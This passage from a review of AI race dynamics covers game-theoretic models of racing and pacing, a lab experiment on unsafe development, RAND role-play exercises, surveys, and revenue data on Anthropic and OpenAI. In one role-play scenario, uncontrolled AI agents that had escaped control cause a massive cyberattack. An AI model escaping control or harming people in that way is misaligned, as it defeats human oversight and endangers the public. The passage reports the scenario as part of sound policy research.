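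The RAND report's model can produce either game, despite the report's title. The dilemma disappears whenever the shared cost is more than half the difference in payoff between coming first and second, no matter how much speed helps. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the shared cost or the payoff difference.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong argue that global competition over AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. They point out that a company can shut people out of its model, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one person's use doesn't leave less of the model for others. Rival countries could therefore both profit from developing AI commercially, and both would benefit from avoiding mistakes, such as military escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other.

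Babic and Wong don't give payoffs. In RAND's terms, they claim that *B* is not far below *A* and that *c* is large. The ease of sharing a model supports the idea that the country in second place would still do well commercially. It is weaker evidence about military power, because a military advantage consists of having something the other side lacks.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In the example where *c* is 10, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if it sees the other accelerate. A country that breaks the arrangement gets a head start for only one round, which is worth a tenth of 12, or 1.2. It still loses 10 from the more dangerous AGI that eventually arrives. Restraint can therefore be stable even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma when played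 once, unless accelerating brings much higher profits before AGI arrives. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh look for conditions under which two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can see the other's progress. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds.

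A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, can jump when a firm crosses the threshold and can keep rising as the firm moves further above it. Even if a firm pauses, a model above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

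A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Each firm's profits therefore grow at rate α − β if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both move at the speed of the safety threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

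- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then holds back until its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it races forever.
- Two level firms race until they reach the threshold, then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would cost too much.

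### When pacing pays

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant, λ. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two strategies are worth:

- Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- Both race: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard reduces their expected value in the same way as a higher discount rate. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when:

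λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

For example, if *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year, the cut-off is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current yearly profit at a hazard of 1 percent, 12.5 times at 2 percent and 11.1 times at 3 percent.

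Below the cut-off, a promise to pace forever can't last. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races gets at least the racing payoff, which is higher than the payoff from pacing.

Above the cut-off, both firms would rather pace together, but they may still race. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. This threshold is higher than the cut-off because a firm that slows alone loses its own growth while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits, whereas if both slow down, each loses less to the other's progress.

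The second cut-off depends on both α and the difference between α and β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the cut-off is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 percent a year.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 2% to 5% a year | Both |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

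When the hazard is high, the firms do not both keep racing, because a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival never did. By staying at the threshold for a while, the leader avoids enough danger to make up for losing part of its lead.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that are level get 16 percent more if both pace themselves than if both race. But if the firm in front slows down and its rival keeps racing even after catching up, the leader gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The leader would therefore be willing to slow down only if it expected its rival to slow down too.

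The range is wider when a rival's progress does more damage, because its width is (1 − *g*)β. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.26, pacing still becomes worthwhile at 2 percent, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 15 percent. Firms in a fiercely competitive market can therefore keep racing even when they agree that they would all be better off slowing down.

These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also punish past behaviour, each can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after a breach. Pacing is then stable whenever it leaves them at least as well off as racing, provided the hazard is low enough for the threat to be believable. This conditional commitment needs no court or regulator to enforce it. A company that restrains itself only if its rivals do may therefore be making the only kind of promise that can last, rather than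 looking for an excuse to break it.

Safety research helps pacing by reducing the growth that firms give up when they stay at the threshold. In the example, the lower cut-off therefore falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, in part of the middle range, firms able to respond to past behaviour could earn even more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. Each firm would accept the danger from the other's turn in return for its own turn, while the public would be exposed to the danger from both.

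### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how advanced their newest models are. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time, *L*, and brings profits and danger only once the firm releases it.

A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. A firm gains more by cheating when the delay is longer, so in the middle range, pacing lasts only if *L* is short enough.

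How short the delay must be depends on the competition. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent a year, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.8 years if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, but only about 11 months if α is 0.30 and β is 0.26.

Above the higher cut-off, pacing can survive any delay. But in this version, it is also an equilibrium at any hazard for two level firms to both race, because neither can lower the danger by slowing down while its rival pushes the frontier forward. Fudenberg and Koh use a looser test of equilibrium here than in their main results, so a higher hazard alone doesn't guarantee that firms will pace.

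One proposal is for firms to let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. This would shorten the time in which a firm could cheat unnoticed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals increases the risk of disaster, but teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can't use the information to punish a rival that speeds up.

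### How demanding the conditions are

Firms have to believe that the danger is high to hold back. A 2 percent risk of disaster each year amounts to an 18 percent risk over ten years. That is well above the 5 to 10 percent in the surveys that Gan cites, though the comparison is rough.

The 2 percent figure also depends on a modest assumption about growth. If racing together raised profits at a rate of 0.20 a year instead of 0.04, the lower cut-off would be 10 percent a year. Larger expected gains from AI therefore make restraint harder to sustain if the danger stays the same.

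In this model, a danger gives the firms a reason to hold back only if it threatens their own profits. They would have reason to hold back to avoid a small accident that led a government to shut down the industry, but not to avoid a larger one that hurt many people and left both companies in business.

Both firms also have to know where the safety threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms can see it and that it rises at the same speed however much they spend on safety. In practice, no one can measure safety well enough to locate such a threshold. Two companies that both wanted to pace could still disagree about whether they had passed it, and each could mistake the other's honest judgement for cheating.

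The model has only two firms, so it can't show how many competitors are too many, but it gives a reason to think a third could cause trouble. As in Polborn's model, one reckless firm is enough to endanger everyone, so each additional firm has to be convinced of the danger and let the others check its progress.

### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

A leader may be able to persuade a competitor to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft GovAI paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its technology and the lagging state stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

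In the model, research produces useful discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, sharing ends for good and each state goes back to deciding for itself whether to race.

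The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

If everyday AI discoveries aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes even without a deal. If they are worth more, the laggard may keep racing however far behind it is, and a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the two states make a deal if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to share nothing.

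Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. In the same example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If that reduction falls to 1, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to concede anything.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it succeeds. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or go back to racing while it still has a chance. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to return. In other cases, only payments work.

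Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes hold even if the leader can't detect secret research. The laggard has little reason to cheat when transformative AI is probably far off or when accidents are likely and damaging. A deal can also work when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, but the leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule, and the deal collapses if a run of bad luck leaves it with nothing to share.

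Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected, and the final treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

The treaty is imperfect evidence for the model. Alliances also gave many countries protection without weapons of their own, and some research found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek a bomb. Stafford and Trager acknowledge both points and a historian's argument that the United States did not intend such a trade when it signed.

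This kind of AI bargain also does not slow the leader, which keeps working towards transformative AI while the laggard accepts that it will lose. The model omits spending on safety, but Stafford and Trager expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Governments can change these incentives by setting a minimum level of safety, but the effect depends on which companies the rule covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and the two share the revenue.

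In the simplest example, each company gets half the revenue, every unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's safety cost is the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Leaving aside spending on performance, each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's final product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, a standard it already meets. The developer can now add nothing to safety and leave the specialist to do all the work. It then receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. The specialist adds just enough to comply, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

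A stronger rule that binds both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, each receives 0.5, pays 0.25 and keeps 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't achieve this with a simple promise, because the specialist would gain by adding less once the developer had reached 0.5.

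Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with costs of this general form, if each company would otherwise invest in both performance and safety, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire. A rule that binds only the developer does not backfire. The model has no rival developers, so it can't show how regulation affects the frontier race. It is more relevant to the adoption race, in which a government might be tempted to regulate hospitals and banks but not their suppliers.

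### When competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also models a supplier and its customers, but includes several customers that compete with one another. These might be travel agencies that use the same AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training reduces this damage, which helps the agency take business from its rivals.

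Each company therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Suppose the companies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the supplier adds little safety training itself. By Tsoy's formulas, two competing companies then bring safety to 29 percent above the industry's most profitable level, and five bring it to 91 percent above.

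However, competition can also reduce safety, because it lowers profits and so gives each company less to gain from making its product safer. In the same example, the safety level is about 20 percent lower with five companies than with two. The industry's preferred level falls even further, which is the only reason the actual level exceeds it by more with five companies.

The supplier may also invest too little in safety, since its fees capture only part of the benefit to customers. It has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because the same work makes all their products safer.

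In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the supplier or its customers never lowers total safety, though a very strict one could make AI unprofitable to adopt. Tsoy attributes the absence of the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues find to two differences between the models: Laufer and colleagues use simpler cost assumptions, and they don't model competition and fee bargaining directly.

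Competition raises safety spending in this model because a company that sells a faulty product pays for the fault. The result doesn't extend to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out and whose harms are largely shared.

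## Laboratory experiments, role-play exercises and surveys

Real people may not behave like the competitors in economic models, so researchers have run small laboratory races with volunteers and role-played crises with professionals. They have also surveyed experts and voters about the real competition.

### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each player ran an imaginary company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI.

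In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

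| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group. A player who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

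These rules make it hard to keep choosing Safe. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a single Unsafe move carries a risk of only 6.7 percent, so the player expects 103 points, while the rival gets 8.6.

If both players always chose Unsafe, however, each could expect only 27 points when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 7 points when it was 90 percent. Players in those two groups faced a situation much like the prisoner's dilemma. In the 10 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than two careful players.

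### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, but the results didn't support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' general attitude to risk to affect their choices, and measured it by having each player pick one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict how often a player chose Unsafe.

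The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results, because a revised version of their model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. That group chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. But the groups played in different months and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In the main regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

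The findings that gave the study its title are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed. Exploratory findings are more likely to be flukes than predicted ones, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The findings come from 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent.

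The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. In the main regression, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of Unsafe play by 83 percent for a player whose own last move was Safe. The researchers had registered in advance a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others. In a regression of that type, the increase was 33 percent and fell just short of statistical significance.

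Copying can also help safety, since a rival's Safe move made players more likely to switch to Safe. Conditional commitments rely on this kind of behaviour. Similarly, in older experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, many people do whatever their opponent did last.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play in some situations, depending on the player's own last move. The table gives the main regression's estimates of how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each extra step of lead.

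| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe when they were behind, perhaps to catch up, while those who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

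The evidence for the first row is weak. The result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. There is better evidence that the effect of position depends on the player's own last move. In a simpler regression that doesn't separate the four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development.

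The rules of the game make it hard to tell whether falling behind makes players more reckless. An Unsafe move advances a player half a step further than a Safe one, so a player can be ahead only by having chosen Unsafe more often than the rival. People who like taking risks will therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a real effect of being behind. An experiment that gave some players a random head start could separate that effect from players' existing appetite for risk.

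Older contest experiments, which go back to the 1980s, offer broader support for the idea that people gamble when they are losing. In Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, participants often take more risks when they have little chance of winning, when risk-taking improves their standing against others, or when the winner takes most of the prize. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model gamble too. But the experiments' results vary with the rules of the contest, the player's gender and whether the player won or lost earlier contests. The new study tried to fill a gap in this work, since few of the earlier experiments involved a repeated race in which risky moves both speed up progress and build up danger.

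### What the experiment can't test

The main limit of the experiment is that a setback harmed only the player who had been unsafe, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when the risk is shared. They might be more careful when others could get hurt, or less careful because someone else would bear part of the loss.

The experiment shows how people respond to each other once they are in a race, but it doesn't measure the effect of competition itself. Every player had a rival and raced for the same prize, so there was no comparison group to show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival or with a smaller reward for coming first.

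The players were also not executives or officials. They spent about 20 minutes on the study, were paid £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and made their decisions alone. A company's decision to release a model involves engineers, lawyers and a board, any of whom may object.

### Role-play exercises

Role-play exercises put people in more realistic positions than experiments in which they only choose between two options. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players represent governments such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They can talk to one another and draw on what they know from their own work.

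The drawback of this realism is that the designers decide much of what happens. If they cast players as rival powers in an AI race, the race is partly built into the game. Other exercises begin with an American government already leading an international agreement to pause, so their players face a different problem.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their careers and knowledge. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it.

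Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. Rivalry could therefore do damage even after an accident, because a government that wrongly blamed its rival might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

Four runs can't show how often a real government would make that mistake. The participants were not a random sample of officials, and people in the same room influence each other, so a game with 16 players counts as one observation rather than 16. A facilitator guides the discussion, and the dangers that come up depend on the scenario. Even if players raced in nine games out of ten, that wouldn't mean real countries have a 90 percent chance of racing.

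Smith and colleagues ran their exercises to learn what information and plans officials would wish they had in a crisis, not to make such predictions. They are leaving judgements about the best policies until they have done many more runs. Exercises are good for finding problems that nobody had thought of, such as a rival being wrongly blamed for an accident, but estimating how likely those problems are requires other evidence.

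### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score over the next five years, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The researchers defined a catastrophe as an outcome such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than human extinction,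 so the figure isn't comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7 percent, when the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little over 40 percent. The experts may therefore see competition as more manageable than the other risks at the top of the list. But the study did not specify the efforts, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another a few reporting rules.

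The wording of the question also limits what the ratings can show. It described competitive dynamics as an AI "race" that increases the risk of developers or states releasing unsafe systems. Experts were therefore rating the harm from a race when its existence and its effect on risk were already part of the definition.

The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and many had volunteered for the study, so those most worried about a risk may have been the most likely to rate it. Specialists in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do. All the experts, including those who hadn't rated competitive dynamics, could name their three greatest concerns, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 percent. Still, the study recorded disagreement,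 which the employees' open letter of July 2026 could not do because only people who agreed with it would sign.

### What the public would choose

Politicians sometimes justify loose AI rules by saying that the country must not fall behind. Polls can test whether American voters share that view, though the answers depend heavily on the options pollsters offer.

When the question doesn't mention China, large majorities choose caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. This wording favours caution, because few people will choose mistakes and "get it right" implies that going slowly will work.

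Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported keeping the rules, but Gallup didn't ask which rules respondents had in mind.

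In the same Gallup survey, 79 percent of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone can want that lead and still refuse to give up safety rules for it.

Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 whether they would want stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority said yes. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were more divided than Democrats. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters had also wanted to slow China's AI development.

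These polls can't show how much mentioning China changes people's minds, because they also differ in the rest of their wording and in whom they asked. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, ran a better test in 2024 by asking the same people the same question before and after raising the subject. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, only 33 percent of respondents wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group called "a 14% increase". Support started at 19 percent if the group meant percentage points, or at about 29 percent if it meant a relative increase, in which case the effect was small.

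Public support for strict domestic rules doesn't imply support for an agreement with China. In the same 2024 poll, 74 percent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI. Vigers and Lall asked Americans about cooperation with friendly countries instead, and found that 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, while 14 percent wanted the US to work alone.

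In a June 2026 survey of US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent considered them equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Only 43 percent told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. This is well below Gallup's 79 percent, but Pew's figure leaves out people who thought it only somewhat important.

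People's poll answers may not match their behaviour. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China, but also notes that the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. Stated support for safety may be just as unreliable a guide to behaviour, because choosing the cautious answer in a poll has no consequences for the respondent, while some respondents could lose money or jobs if the AI industry slowed down.

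## Statistics on who gains from AI, and whether being first matters

Slowing down means losing much more of the economic gains from AI if they go to whoever moves first than if latecomers can catch up. The evidence on whether moving first matters differs for the companies that sell AI, the firms that use it and the countries that hope to grow richer from it.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI released the industry's first hit product, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Anthropic began selling access to its Claude models early the next year. In 2025 OpenAI was still well ahead, with audited revenue of $13.07 billion. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes that figure from a financial statement published by a journalist. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion that year, up from $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) takes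 Anthropic's figures from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

A week later, Anthropic added its results for the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

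OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so comparisons for 2026 rely on annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

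| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025, audited | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | about $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |

OpenAI and Anthropic may not count revenue in the same way. Earlier reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue in September at about $70 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said this figure included gross revenue from partnerships, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. If that is right, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, and Anthropic probably moved ahead only in the autumn.

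Anthropic held back a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but it later made up any business it lost by waiting. It did so by getting ahead of OpenAI in tools for coding and office work, where businesses pay more than ordinary users do. Its success is evidence that a company can overcome a rival's early lead, and also that moving early in the right market is an advantage.

### How long a lead lasts

None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are only about four months behind on average.

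Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, equivalent to halving about every four months. A developer that reaches a given level of performance four months after its rivals can therefore expect to charge about half what they charged when they first reached it.

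Sales also seem to follow the quality of the newest model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only about 45 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks growth slowed partly because users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's new one was impressive. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2. Neither episode isolates the effect of quality, since demand may dip in summer and OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July.

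More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that released nothing for six months would not necessarily lose 80 percent of its revenue, because many customers move to a new Claude model because it is available and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. The loss would depend on how many customers left for a rival.

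### Whether customers stay

Customers can switch AI models quickly when their software makes it easy. Vercel runs a platform that lets developers send work to different AI models. Open models processed 13 percent of the text on it in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, perhaps because developers moved their simpler work to cheap models and kept paying for the best model on hard tasks. Switching is unusually easy for Vercel's customers, so other businesses probably move more slowly.

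Anthropic told investors that many large clients had no long-term contract (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*) and that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). Companies try to list every possible risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. Still, the ranking has already changed once, when Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp data (cited in Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

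The best evidence that customers stay is Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that this means customers who together spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left. In June, PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, had conservatively estimated the figure at 140 percent. But high retention in a booming market doesn't prove loyalty, because a customer can spend nine times as much with Anthropic while also spending more with OpenAI.

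Some customers would also find it hard to leave. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that the software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. The article also describes a real shutdown in the summer of 2026, when the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models and it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, an executive at another software company, said that teams with a replacement ready barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. But a sudden shutdown is much harder to handle than a planned move, so neither the poll nor the shutdown measures how many customers a slower developer would keep.

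The analyst Harrison Rolfes argues in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic has to win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that switching suppliers is costly. If he is right, speed matters most while customers are choosing their first supplier, and a lead of a few months then could be worth years of sales.

### What second place is worth

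Investors don't seem to expect one company to capture all the gains from AI. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the price it set for its shares, and about $2 trillion by early December, after the shares had risen 45 percent. OpenAI, which had the lower revenue, was therefore worth roughly three fifths as much as Anthropic.

In the RAND model of two countries racing to AGI, the temptation to accelerate depends on the difference between the payoffs for first and second place. If the model is applied loosely to these companies, their valuations suggest that second place is valuable, but worth about $750 billion less than first. A difference that large could lead a company to cut many corners on safety. The valuations are only a rough guide, because OpenAI's includes investors' hope that it will retake the lead.

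Most of the economic gains from AI are still to come. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Customers have received part of the benefit of AI through lower prices.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It must pay much of this regardless of how many customers it has. OpenAI has commitments of around $750 billion. A developer with commitments this large needs rapid growth even if its customers are willing to wait for the next model. A pause that delayed its revenue would not delay most of its payments.

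### What firms gain from using AI

Firms that buy AI can all use the same models, so they race only if adopting AI early gives them a lasting advantage.

AI has changed how much some workers produce. In a study of 802 software developers, He et al. (July 2026) found that the developers submitted pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code, at 2.09 times the baseline rate. But a pull request can be anything from a major feature to a corrected typo, so doubling the number doesn't necessarily make the product twice as good.

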